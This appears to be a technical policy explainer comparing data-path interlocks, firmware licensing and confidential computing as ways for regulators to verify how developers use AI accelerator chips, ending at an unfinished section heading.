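# Interlocks on AI accelerator data paths compared with firmware and custom-silicon monitors

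## Data paths in an AI server and the parts of a monitoring system

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the calculations that train and run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Developers of the largest models link thousands of these chips into a single machine. Only a few companies make them, and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy data or code. Researchers in AI governance have therefore proposed monitors, attached to the chips or built into them, that would show how owners use the chips.

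One proposal is an interlock, a monitoring component on the path by which data enters and leaves the accelerator. Another is a firmware monitor, which is low-level code that runs on small processors in existing chips. A third is custom silicon, meaning monitoring circuits that a manufacturer designs into a future accelerator, its package or its memory.

### Claims about computation

Suppose a developer wants to prove to an outsider, such as a regulator or a rival government, that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and the total for a training run is a rough proxy for what the model can do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which required developers to report any system whose training took more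 than 10^26 operations. The developer could prove its total directly by handing over the training code, the logs and the weights (the numbers that a model learns), but these are what it most wants to keep secret.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a way around this in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A device attached to the chips collects the details but releases only a signed, abstract claim, such as that the model took less than X FLOPs, without giving the exact figure. They call the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

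A developer can misreport how it uses its chips, so counting them and trusting its account is not enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer with its own data centre that reports using 80% of its computing power to serve users and 20% to train models, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. The developer could also present several training runs as unrelated when each one continues from the last. A monitor on a single accelerator would probably miss both deceptions, because each accelerator on its own appears to be doing standard matrix multiplications. The evidence is in how data moves between chips and in and out of the cluster.

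Some claims require more from a monitor than others. O'Gara and colleagues start with compute accounting, which needs only signed measurements of activity, such as clock cycles. Workload classification goes further and determines whether the chips are training a model, serving one or doing something unrelated to AI. Detailed workload verification checks properties of the model or its data, such as whether the training set included material relevant to building weapons.

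### One training step through a rack

Nvidia's NVL72 systems put 72 GPUs in a rack. According to Petrie and Aarne, each compute tray in the Blackwell generation holds two boards, each with one CPU, two GPUs and two network interface controllers (NICs), which connect a server to the data-centre network. The newer Vera Rubin generation keeps the ratio of two GPUs to one CPU.

A training step begins on the CPU. A framework such as PyTorch turns the developer's model into a graph of operations and divides the work among the GPUs. The CPU sends each GPU its share as kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the processor. For each kernel, the GPU reads weights and earlier results from HBM, does the arithmetic and writes new results back.

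A large model spans many GPUs, which have to exchange partial results during computation. Within a rack, these results travel over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between accelerators, through switches in separate trays. Traffic to GPUs in other racks leaves through the NICs onto the back-end network. It typically includes the corrections to the weights that every copy of the model needs at the end of each training step. A separate front-end network connects the rack to storage and the internet, and can carry training data in and snapshots of the weights out. A management network carries reports on the hardware's physical state from a module called the baseboard management controller.

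These paths differ greatly in capacity. Petrie and Aarne base their estimates on the H100 figures below. The figures for Rubin, the GPU in Nvidia's newest shipping system, come from the company's specification.

| Path | What it carries | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM | Weights and intermediate results | about 3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink | Partial results between GPUs | 900 GB/s | 3 TB/s |
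| Link to the CPU | Kernels and input data | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | 1.8 TB/s per pair of GPUs (NVLink-C2C) |
| Network | Traffic to other racks | by way of PCIe | 0.45 TB/s, both directions together |

Older pages list Rubin with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth. Nvidia lowered both figures on its product page in September 2026 without announcing the change, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

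The closer a monitor sits to the chip, the more data it has to handle. On Rubin, memory traffic can run about 43 times as fast as network traffic, so a component that easily keeps up at the edge of the server would be far too slow next to the memory. NVLink also gets faster with each generation, so an interlock built for one generation would be too slow for the next. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* lists NVLink at 900 GB/s per GPU in 2022, 1,800 GB/s in 2024 and 3,000 GB/s in 2026.

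The layout raises a second difficulty because data can enter a real GPU by more than one path. Petrie and Aarne draw their interlock as the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. In Rubin, according to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the CPU link and NVLink are in separate chiplets at opposite ends of the package. A monitor in the NIC observes neither link directly. It can still be the only way in and out if the protected boundary encloses every GPU that shares an NVLink network, which in an NVL72 means the whole rack.

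Network traffic may also take two paths. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists 1.6 Tb/s per GPU through Nvidia's ConnectX-9 NICs, or 0.4 TB/s counting both directions. Nvidia's total is 0.05 TB/s higher, and the difference matches one GPU's share of the tray's 800 Gb/s BlueField-4, a second kind of network processor. Nvidia does not break down its total, so this explanation is only inferred from the arithmetic. If it is right, a monitor confined to the ConnectX cards would miss a ninth of the network capacity.

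### The parts of a monitor

A flexHEG has two main components, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small auxiliary processor that observes an accelerator, checks its use against rules and signs the result. It can be much simpler than the accelerator, and its designers could publish the whole design without revealing a chipmaker's trade secrets. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around both processors that reveals or responds to tampering. Without it, an owner could rewire the board and feed the guarantee processor false readings.

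Neither component was a product when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. They mention one flexHEG prototype, which takes high-resolution measurements of power use. Their interlock was only a design, but it relies on several techniques that chipmakers already use in their products.

Firmware is low-level code that runs on a device's own embedded processors. An Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 such processors alongside its main computing units. With secure boot, the device checks the firmware's cryptographic signature at start-up and rejects any code the manufacturer has not signed. An old version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so rollback protection keeps a version number in secure memory and refuses firmware with a lower one. Together these defences make it hard for the chip's owner to remove a firmware monitor, but they also stop any third party from installing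 one without the manufacturer's help.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about which hardware and code it is running. The device generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key inside and shares the public key in advance. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that a statement signed with the private key came from that device and that nobody has altered it since. O'Gara and colleagues would sign measurements of computation the same way. A valid signature does not show that a measurement is correct, because the device would also sign a wrong measurement from a meter that an attacker had tampered with.

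Direct memory access (DMA) lets one device read another device's memory without going through the CPU's software. NICs can read HBM this way, and Nvidia also supports this for other companies' devices. A monitor outside the GPU can use DMA to read weights and intermediate results that never cross the network. But the data passes through other components before it reaches the monitor, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify it there.

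### Where the monitor sits and how it gets there

It is easy to run two questions together here. One is where the monitor sits. It can be on the data path, so that traffic must pass through it or through a buffer that it can read, or it can be beside the path and take readings from there. The other is how the monitor gets there, which could be by a firmware update, as a retrofitted part or in new silicon. "Interlock" is an answer to the question of position, while "firmware" and "custom silicon" are answers to the question of delivery. Petrie and Aarne discuss options for every combination:

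| Delivery | On the data path | Beside the data path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firmware update | New code for the NIC already in the server | New code for the management processors inside the GPU |
| Retrofitted part | A replacement NIC, or a relay or switch on the network | A card in a spare PCIe slot that reads HBM by DMA |
| New silicon | A block on the accelerator die, a chiplet near it or logic in the HBM, with traffic passing through | A guarantee processor on the die that takes measurements inside the chip |

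The categories overlap in the NIC. Modern NICs already contain programmable processors and encryption hardware, and they sit on the path between racks. If a NIC's maker signed suitable new code, the card might become both an interlock and a firmware monitor without anyone opening the server. For the ConnectX cards in Nvidia's racks, that maker is Nvidia itself. An operator could also swap the card for one from another manufacturer, as Petrie and Aarne say Amazon is doing in its NVL72 systems, but would have to be willing to change a component on which the whole cluster's performance depends.

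Asking whether an interlock is better than firmware therefore means little until both questions are answered. It is more useful to compare a component at the edge of the server, which outgoing traffic must pass through, with code inside the GPU, which can observe much of the chip but is not in the traffic's path.

How a monitor is delivered also determines which accelerators it can cover. A change to the silicon cannot add a monitor to chips that have already left the factory. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, reports that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs if all of them are NVL72s. Only firmware, retrofitted parts or ordinary software could bring those GPUs under a monitoring scheme.

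Software is the quickest of these. It would run on the CPU in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from other programs, and the hardware would use its keys to sign a record of the code and data loaded for a training run. This makes records harder to fake, but the owner could still run other software with no monitor in it.

### Verification and enforcement

Verification means proving how someone has used their accelerators, while enforcement means preventing future uses that would break a rule. A monitor could verify or enforce the same rule. For example, it could certify that a finished model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, or it could halt the training run at that limit.

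For verification, the monitor only has to observe and sign. If a developer cannot produce a certificate, people such as a regulator or the other parties to a treaty impose the consequences. An enclosure that shows if it has been opened is enough, provided that inspectors check it. This works against a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects not to be caught.

An overt adversary is willing to break the rules openly, so a broken seal will not deter it. Enforcement against such an adversary needs a monitor that can block the accelerator and an enclosure that disables the chip before the attacker can bypass the monitor. Updates can be voluntary when an owner only wants to prove compliance, because the signed certificate shows which rules were in force. An owner subject to enforcement could decline them, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor stop the chip unless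 it receives new firmware regularly, for example every three months.

A monitor can enforce a rule without sitting on the data path. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would let an accelerator run only while it holds a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If the regulator renewed the licence only after seeing evidence of compliant use, a system that only verifies past use would also help control future use, with no new hardware. That control would be only as strong as the existing chip's defences against tampering.

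### Four criteria

Petrie and Aarne set out 25 design goals for a full flexHEG, including accurate timekeeping and compatibility with standard racks. Most of the differences between the options fall under four broader criteria.

Access is which data a monitor can read, and whether it reads that data directly or through components the owner might have altered. Performance is how much the monitor slows the system and how much power and chip area it uses, which depends heavily on which of the rack's data paths it has to keep up with. Tamper resistance is the effort an attacker needs to disable or deceive the monitor, including an attacker who owns the building and has months to work. Auditability is how far an outsider who trusts neither the manufacturer nor the owner can confirm that the monitor works as intended and contains no back door. Monitors with better access tend to be harder to audit.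 For example, the processors inside a GPU have some of the best access to the GPU's work, but their design is proprietary, so outsiders will find it hard to check.

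## The case for firmware on existing chips

Supporters of firmware argue that it can run on hardware data centres already own. The manufacturer can reprogram the small processors inside a GPU with an update, so nobody has to design a new component, open a server or wait for the next generation of chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimates that engineers could build a proof of concept for one such monitor in three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, both new chips and chips already sold could run it within a year. These estimates are rough because chipmakers do not publish the details on which the work depends.

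### Processors already in the server

Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 management processors, which use RISC-V, an open-source instruction set. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the GPU's driver on the CPU. According to a description that Petrie and Aarne quote, it has "full access to everything in the GPU, including access to the memory controllers". If that is right, code on this processor could read weights and intermediate results without the data leaving the chip. To falsify its readings, an attacker would have to alter signals inside the die, which is much harder than altering traffic on a circuit board.

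Even with access, these small cores, which exist to manage the chip, could only sample the data that a Rubin GPU moves to and from memory at up to 19.2 TB per second. They could, however, read the GPU's performance counters, which keep running totals of things like memory accesses and traffic between chips. Most firmware proposals rely on totals like these and don't inspect the data itself.

Monitoring firmware could also run on the server's management controller. In an NVL72, the controller is on a plug-in module that closely follows the Datacenter Secure Control Module industry standard. It already receives readings of the board's power use, and Petrie and Aarne think an operator might be able to configure it to read HBM as well. The accelerators' speed does not depend on it, so changing it carries less risk than changing a network card. But it is off the main data path, and its readings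 may be easier for an attacker to falsify.

Chipmakers have used embedded processors to restrict their customers before. Many Intel CPUs contain the Management Engine, a separate closed-source processor that Intel has used for anti-theft features and for licensing extra capabilities. In 2021 Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. Petrie expects licensing an AI chip would probably be simpler, because a licence, unlike the mining limit, does not have to distinguish between kinds of workload.

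### Offline licensing, step by step

Petrie's design, called offline licensing, lets a chip run only while it has an unused licence from a regulator. The licence is a small file, so a chip with no internet connection can still use one. The owner could email the regulator a list of chip IDs and load the licences by hand.

Each licence contains the ID of one chip, the number of clock cycles it may run and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is inside the firmware, where the owner cannot replace it without invalidating the manufacturer's signature. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

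1. It searches its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a licence. The licence must carry the chip's own ID, a number higher than any the chip has used before, a sensible allowance and a valid signature.
2. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error, requests one and does no computation.
3. If there is one, the chip stores the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a usage meter.
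4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under six days at 2 billion cycles a second. The licence expires only through use, so an owner could save up licences and keep running the chip after the regulator had stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could ask for attestation that a chip has used its old licences before granting new ones.

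The firmware counts clock cycles rather than FLOPs because it only has to switch chips on or off, and every AI chip can count cycles. Most chips probably have several clocks, which the firmware could compare for signs of tampering. However, the regulator learns only roughly how long a chip ran, not what it computed. A cycle count can set an upper limit on the FLOPs in a training run, but it cannot distinguish a training run from a month of serving users.

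Recording which licences have been used is one of the harder parts. If the chip kept its list in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory, use a licence and then restore the copy to use it again. Signing the list would not help, because the old list also has a valid signature. Petrie prefers eFuses, links that a chip can burn once and never restore, which can also store the minimum firmware version for rollback protection. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare eFuses.

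That limit affects how quickly a regulator could act. Suppose each licence burned one fuse, and a chip with 100 spare fuses had to last five years. Each licence would then have to cover about 18 days on average, and in practice more, because the chip loses any unspent allowance when it powers down. Longer licences save fuses, but they also let a chip run longer after the regulator decides to stop it.

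A chip without secure memory could instead generate a request containing a new random number at every start-up and wait for the regulator to sign it. An old reply would not match the new number. This loses much of the convenience of working offline, since the regulator's staff or an automated service there must answer whenever a chip restarts.

The H100 seems to have most of what the design needs. Petrie cites Nvidia's product brief, which lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. Rollback protection requires secure memory for the version number, so the chip must have some, but it is unclear how much is left for licences.

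Physical attacks remain possible, including known ways to bypass secure boot. The design relies on these attacks being hard to scale, because an attacker would have to do delicate work or use expensive equipment, and repeat the attack reliably on thousands of chips.

Customers might not install the update on chips they already own. Petrie suggests that governments could require installation by law, or make it a condition of favourable treatment when the customer next applies to buy chips. Manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Once updated, the chip must raise its minimum version number so that rollback protection prevents a return to the older firmware.

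### The CNAS and RAND proposals

The idea of offline licensing comes from two January 2024 reports. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* for RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. Both reports surveyed a range of mechanisms, and Petrie set out to design the simplest possible version of offline licensing.

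The RAND report's proposal would allow finer control than an on/off switch. According to the account of it in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the H100 already has counters for FLOPs, instructions, memory accesses, power use and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. With some additional logic, a licence could set a maximum for any of these. For example, a regulator could cap how much data a chip exchanges with neighbouring chips, which would make it less useful for large training runs but still usable for smaller jobs.

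RAND also proposed a "fixed set", which O'Gara and colleagues describe as a group of chips that exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. Each chip would hold a list of the partners it may connect to and stop working if it detected a change. Firmware on the chips or network switches could enforce this limit. However, chips in large clusters fail regularly, and replacing one would require a secure way to change the list.

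CNAS expected the work to take longer than Petrie's few months. Ansari cites its estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to implement on-chip mechanisms in full, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to spread. The estimates differ mostly because Petrie's covers only a minimal implementation that accepts the weaknesses of present hardware.

Still, two years have passed since the shorter estimate, and in April 2026 Ansari classed on-chip compute metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. The main advantage claimed for firmware, that it can be developed quickly, is therefore still a forecast. The lack of a prototype does not show that the engineering is harder than Petrie thought, since only a chipmaker can load new firmware onto its own GPUs and outside researchers cannot test the estimate.

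Ansari also considers the existing counters the weakest basis for metering against an owner who wants to cheat. Engineers designed them for debugging, and the firmware's ordinary interfaces give access to them. They would suit a domestic scheme in which cloud companies cooperate.

### Signed records of a training run

The software option uses confidential computing, which runs code in a trusted execution environment and encrypts its data. Recent Nvidia GPUs already support this, so the monitor's designers do not need to write new firmware.

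In Petrie and Aarne's outline, the hardware would use its keys at start-up to certify the software already loaded and a temporary session key. The session key would then sign all code and data that the developer loads later. The developer would give the full logs to an auditor, who would check them against the signatures and determine whether the run followed the rules. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have been developing similar products.

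In this basic form the auditor sees the developer's code and data, which is what the developer wanted to avoid. Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to automate the check inside the protected environment:

- The developer builds its model through an approved programming interface that blocks anything against the rules.
- Software scans the code and usage data and infers what kind of workload it is.
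- The developer makes a specific claim about why the run complies, and software verifies only that claim.

If the run passes, the session key signs a certificate, and no other information has to leave the machine.

Nvidia's existing system covers the start of this process. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a private signing key into each GPU, where neither software nor firmware can read it. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a remote service checks signed reports from the GPU and CPU against a list of known-good values. The owner of a model releases its decryption key only after the reports pass this check, which normally happens once, at start-up.

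Nvidia built its confidential computing system to protect a customer's model and data from whoever runs the data centre, not to tell a regulator what the customer is doing. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* cautions that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself". Additional software would have to log the code and data and determine whether a run was permissible.

The bigger limit is that the owner can still run other software outside the protected environment. Suppose a developer has 1,000 servers. It could run its declared work on 800 of them with protection on and give the auditor accurate logs with valid signatures, while training an undeclared model on the other 200 with protection off.

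A few technical restrictions narrow the gap slightly. For confidential containers, one way to run protected software, Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* requires the operator to put every GPU on a host into protected mode and assign them all to one virtual machine. A developer using confidential containers could therefore hold back an entire server, but not just two GPUs on a declared one.

Closing the gap would require a list of every chip the developer owns and some measure of how long each has run. The two kinds of firmware monitor complement each other here. If a GPU's signed meter showed 30 days of use and the workload logs accounted for only 20, the developer would have to explain the difference before the regulator renewed its licences.

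### What Nvidia's confidential computing covers in late 2026

When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's early-access version worked only within a single server and did not support Grace, the CPU in its NVL72 racks. Anyone training a large model would have had little use for it. In August 2025, release notes from Nvidia (2025) still gave each B200, a GPU of the Blackwell generation, its own separate virtual machine. Coverage has since grown to a whole rack:

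| System | Largest protected group | NVLink traffic within the group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HGX H100 and H200 (Hopper) | 8 GPUs | Not encrypted |
| HGX B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

Nvidia left NVLink encryption out of the Hopper systems to improve performance, although attestation covers the GPUs and the four switches between them. The cloud company Corvex (2026) announced in March that it had put the encrypted eight-GPU version into production on B200 servers. The rack-wide version arrived with Vera Rubin, which encrypts every bus in the rack, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia reports a slowdown of a few per cent for the Blackwell Ultra servers it tested.

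For an auditor, it matters who controls the software underneath the protected workload on the newest systems. With a confidential virtual machine or container, the hardware isolates the workload from the host's software. Nvidia also offers a bare-metal mode, aimed at AI labs with dedicated servers, in which the customer runs everything on the host. According to Nvidia's documentation, the customer's host software and administrators remain trusted in this mode. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential-computing services, reports that Nvidia announced bare-metal support for existing Grace Blackwell systems on 21 October 2026, and that customers must build and harden the host's operating system themselves.

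That arrangement suits a lab that wants to keep its weights from a cloud provider. It is less helpful to a regulator, who needs to check the lab's own claims. Attestation could still show that the GPUs are genuine and in the right mode, but the auditor would also have to examine the lab's host software before relying on any log that software produced.

The other feature is that protection extends no further than one rack, Nvidia's largest protected group. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 GPUs. On NVL72 racks, a run of that size would span about 1,400 separate groups. An auditor would have to combine their records and make sure that no rack was missing. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for confidential containers that relies on other measures to secure networks and storage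 outside the protected hardware. An interlock in the network card would sit in the path of the traffic between racks.

### Dependence on the manufacturer

Secure boot lets the manufacturer block any firmware monitor, and outsiders do not know Nvidia's GPUs well enough to write one. Other companies make some of the server's parts and sign the firmware for them, so a regulator refused by Nvidia could in principle approach one of those companies. But a monitor on those parts would lack the access to the GPU's interior that makes firmware attractive.

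Confidential computing involves a similar dependence, because Nvidia runs the three services that check attestations, supply the known-good values and report whether a certificate is still valid. Terms that Nvidia (2026) updated in September place use of the system under its software licence.

The signing key is also a single point of failure. Anyone who stole it could sign firmware with the monitor removed, and an employee could add a back door to an official release. An accidental flaw would have much the same effect, because a chip will keep accepting the flawed version until its owner installs a later one that blocks it. To safeguard the regulator's key, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each licence, but the firmware itself needs only the manufacturer's signature.

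Firmware monitoring requires trust in the chipmaker, which is a bigger problem for some governments than for others. The US government could order an American company to ship an update and punish the company for cheating. A rival government that signed a treaty with the United States would have to accept that company's word about the code, because its own experts would struggle to inspect code on proprietary chips.

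Nvidia might have commercial reasons to help. Petrie argues that licensing could let chipmakers sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude, and the RAND report's stated purpose, in its subtitle, is to find technical ways to exempt chips from those controls. O'Gara and colleagues add that a manufacturer could use the same mechanisms to enforce its own terms of service, such as rules against using cheaper gaming GPUs for AI training in data centres. Because of the conflict of interest, Petrie would let manufacturers distribute the licence files but not decide who gets a licence.

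### Firmware as a first step

People who favour firmware may also support an interlock or custom silicon. Petrie presents the firmware design as a stopgap and expects more secure hardware to arrive in two to four years. The licence format could stay the same, so a regulator could set up its procedures now and keep them when the chips improved. A year later, Petrie and Aarne proposed the interlock for cases that need stronger guarantees, because it does not require trust in the accelerator's internal operation. Ansari similarly recommends existing counters for domestic rules in the near term and enclosed guarantee processors where more is at stake.

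Some of the software could also carry over. Petrie and Aarne see confidential computing as a good place to develop automated checks that would later run on a guarantee processor, since anyone with a supported server can start today. The checks would transfer only if the new hardware received the same information about the workload. A program that examines a developer's source code, for instance, would be of little use on a monitor that receives only the data passing through a network card.

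## The case for an interlock on the data path

A firmware monitor runs inside a chip that outsiders cannot inspect, and it needs the chipmaker's signature. Supporters of the interlock want to avoid both problems by placing the monitor outside the accelerator's own logic and sending all traffic through it. The monitor would depend much less on what the accelerator reports about itself. But it would have to keep up with the traffic, and a fault in it could stop the accelerator.

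### From gating instructions to following data

The idea began with David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In his original vision, as Petrie and colleagues describe it, each device would enforce rules that several governments had agreed on, entirely by itself, with no software bugs and no way for anyone to tamper with it. The device would never have to report to an authority, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that a later update could not require owners to report what they were doing.

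An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, listed the parts needed for this vision, including an "accelerator interlock". In the memo's example, the interlock would control what the accelerator could run by making instructions pass through a compliance processor, which later papers call the guarantee processor, before the main chip could load them. According to the memo, checks on the device would also remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections.

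*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report that followed in the same month, proposed that the interlock should ideally collect the accelerator's input and output data, memory snapshots and usage metrics as well as its instructions. But if a GPU's design is secret or too complicated to check, a monitor cannot fully trust the readings that the GPU supplies. The report therefore set a minimum that does not require this trust. All information entering or leaving the chip would go through the separate processor, which would also count its own clock cycles.

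By April 2025 this minimum had become the centre of the design. Petrie and Aarne value the interlock mostly because it shows how data moves between accelerators. Over the same period, Petrie and colleagues gave up several of the original ambitions, at least for the first versions:

| Original ambition | Why they dropped it |
| --- | --- |
| The device checks every rule automatically | A chip cannot measure malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic check that a determined cheat could not fool |
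| No authority knows who owns the chips or where they are | Someone has to share information about whatever the device cannot check. Early devices would also need occasional inspections, which require a register of owners and locations |
| Everyone can rely on flawless software and tamper protection | Nobody could justify so much trust in a technology before it had seen wide use |
| The chip enforces binding international rules | States might see this as a violation of their sovereignty, and it could be less stable than an agreement based on verification |
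| The rules permanently restrict future updates | Designers would need a formal definition of ideas such as "backdoor", plus a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could correct later |

The 2025 design still allows enforcement by the chip, but the device can also be used only to verify claims. Verification is easier for the interlock because it can record what passes and leave some of the checking until later, whereas a monitor that blocks forbidden instructions has to interpret each one before it runs.

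### Treating the accelerator as a black box

If all data must cross the interlock, the monitor has a chance to observe every transfer in which an accelerator receives another chip's results or passes on its own. The monitor can therefore establish which chips worked together, when, and how much data they exchanged, whatever happened inside them. In this sense, Petrie and Aarne say, an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. The argument holds only if the secure enclosure blocks every other route to the chip.

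Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s behind interlocks for 14 days, and the records show that the chips exchanged data only with one another. Petrie and Aarne put an H100's top speed at about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Even if every chip ran at that speed throughout, the cluster would have performed about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. A verifier could therefore rule out a larger total without reading any counters inside the GPUs.

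Like the cycle count in offline licensing, this gives only an upper limit. It also leaves out any work that went into data the developer brought in from elsewhere, such as a partly trained model. To prove a tighter figure, a developer would also have to supply evidence from inside the accelerators.

The guarantee processor could also check some of the accelerator's work directly, by repeating a random sample of its calculations and comparing the answers. The developer would have to declare which operation each calculation was supposed to perform, but the guarantee processor would not need information about how the GPU carried it out. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to have about as much computing power as one of the 192 main processing units in a Blackwell GPU.

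Designing the monitor requires so little knowledge of the chip's internals that its designers need less help from the chipmaker and could adapt it to a new accelerator more quickly. This matters for an international agreement, which might have to cover Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and the accelerators of countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest products, perhaps at short notice. Petrie and colleagues add in their interim report that a separate chip with clear access to the communication channels would probably be easier to audit than a block inside a closed-source accelerator, especially for a government that can see little of the supply chain.

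However, a separate monitor is easier to leave out. Someone who intercepted accelerators before the factory attached their monitors would have unrestricted chips. The interim report suggests pairing the two cryptographically, so that an accelerator cannot operate without its own monitor. But the accelerator's designer would presumably have to build in that pairing, which brings back some of the dependence that the black-box approach is meant to avoid. Without the pairing, a treaty would have to rely on counting chips as they leave the factory.

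### Four places to put the interlock

Petrie and Aarne list four possible positions for an interlock. The table uses their H100 figures to estimate how much traffic it might have to handle in each.

| Position | Traffic it could intercept | H100 data rate | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block on the accelerator die | Whichever links the designer routes through it, possibly including memory | From 128 GB/s for PCIe to about 3 TB/s for HBM | Takes up space where layout affects memory speed |
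| Chiplet beside the die | Links that pass through the chiplet | 128 GB/s for PCIe, 900 GB/s for NVLink | Also competes for space near the die, and may cover only some links |
| Part of the HBM | Reads and writes of weights and intermediate results | About 3 TB/s | Has to keep up with the busiest path in the system |
| Separate network relay or switch | Traffic between servers or racks | Up to 128 GB/s by way of PCIe | Cannot intercept data that stays inside the server or rack |

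A block on the die could have the most complete access, since every link starts or ends there. But the chipmaker has to include it in the design, and a poor layout would slow memory access. A chiplet would leave the main die mostly unchanged, although one chiplet may not be enough. On Rubin, the link to the CPU and the NVLink connections leave the package at opposite ends, so Nvidia would have to monitor both ends or reroute one of the links.

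An interlock in the HBM would be close to the model. It could take snapshots of memory and check a sample of the accelerator's calculations against the stored data. HBM is also simpler than a GPU and varies less between accelerators, so a design might transfer more easily. But when Petrie and Aarne wrote, HBM had little or no programmable computing ability, and manufacturers such as Samsung were still trying to add it.

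The relay's task is by far the easiest, because it handles the least data and a small delay there does less harm. It also takes up none of the limited space beside the chip. Its drawback is that much of the computation happens without any data reaching it.

In all four positions, designers could leave most of the work of moving data to ordinary hardware. Petrie and Aarne's ideal interlock has direct access to a simple part of the path, such as a buffer where data waits briefly, and direct control of the encryption hardware. An easier version that only reads the buffer could still record traffic, but it could not control which other chips can decrypt it.

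### The network card version

Petrie and Aarne consider the NIC the most promising component for outside engineers to modify, because of its position and because it already has programmable processors and encryption circuits. One NIC, Nvidia's ConnectX-8, handles up to 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s).

When a GPU sends a model's weight updates to a GPU in another rack, the data reaches the NIC over PCIe and enters a buffer. The guarantee processor, which could be a small block inside the NIC, reads a fraction of the data there and records the size and destination of the transfer. The encryption circuits then encrypt the data with a key that the guarantee processor controls, and the NIC sends it on. The receiving NIC decrypts the data and confirms that nobody has altered it.

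The NIC could also use DMA to read the GPU's memory. The guarantee processor could then compare the data that left the server with what was in HBM, or recompute a sample of results that never crossed the network. But when Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from reading GPU memory, so an owner might have had to choose between protecting that memory and letting the monitor read it. Petrie and Aarne thought Nvidia might need to change this restriction anyway to make confidential computing efficient across many servers.

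A NIC interlock would largely lack one function from the 2024 memo, which is gating every instruction sent to the GPU, because kernels normally go from the CPU to the GPU inside the same server. It could block communication with the rest of the cluster, which would cripple a large training run but not a job that fits inside the protected boundary. To identify the operations the GPU performs, it would need declarations from the CPU or the GPU, which it could check through DMA.

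For a NIC with a purpose-built guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne specify:

- encryption hardware that runs at 800 or 1,600 Gb/s, or has a clear path to those speeds
- a buffer large enough for the guarantee processor to read a small fraction of the passing data
- DMA access to the accelerator's memory
- enough permanent storage for months of logs
- secure boot with rollback protection

The upper speed matches the 1,600 Gb/s that each Rubin GPU has through its ConnectX-9 cards. Very fast commercial NICs already exist, but they tend to limit the processing that customers can add. Research cards that engineers can customise more freely are often slower.

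A third party could replace the NIC without redesigning the GPU. If a better position became available later, engineers could also reuse much of the work by moving the same guarantee processor and code to a chiplet or the HBM.

### What Amazon's Nitro system shows

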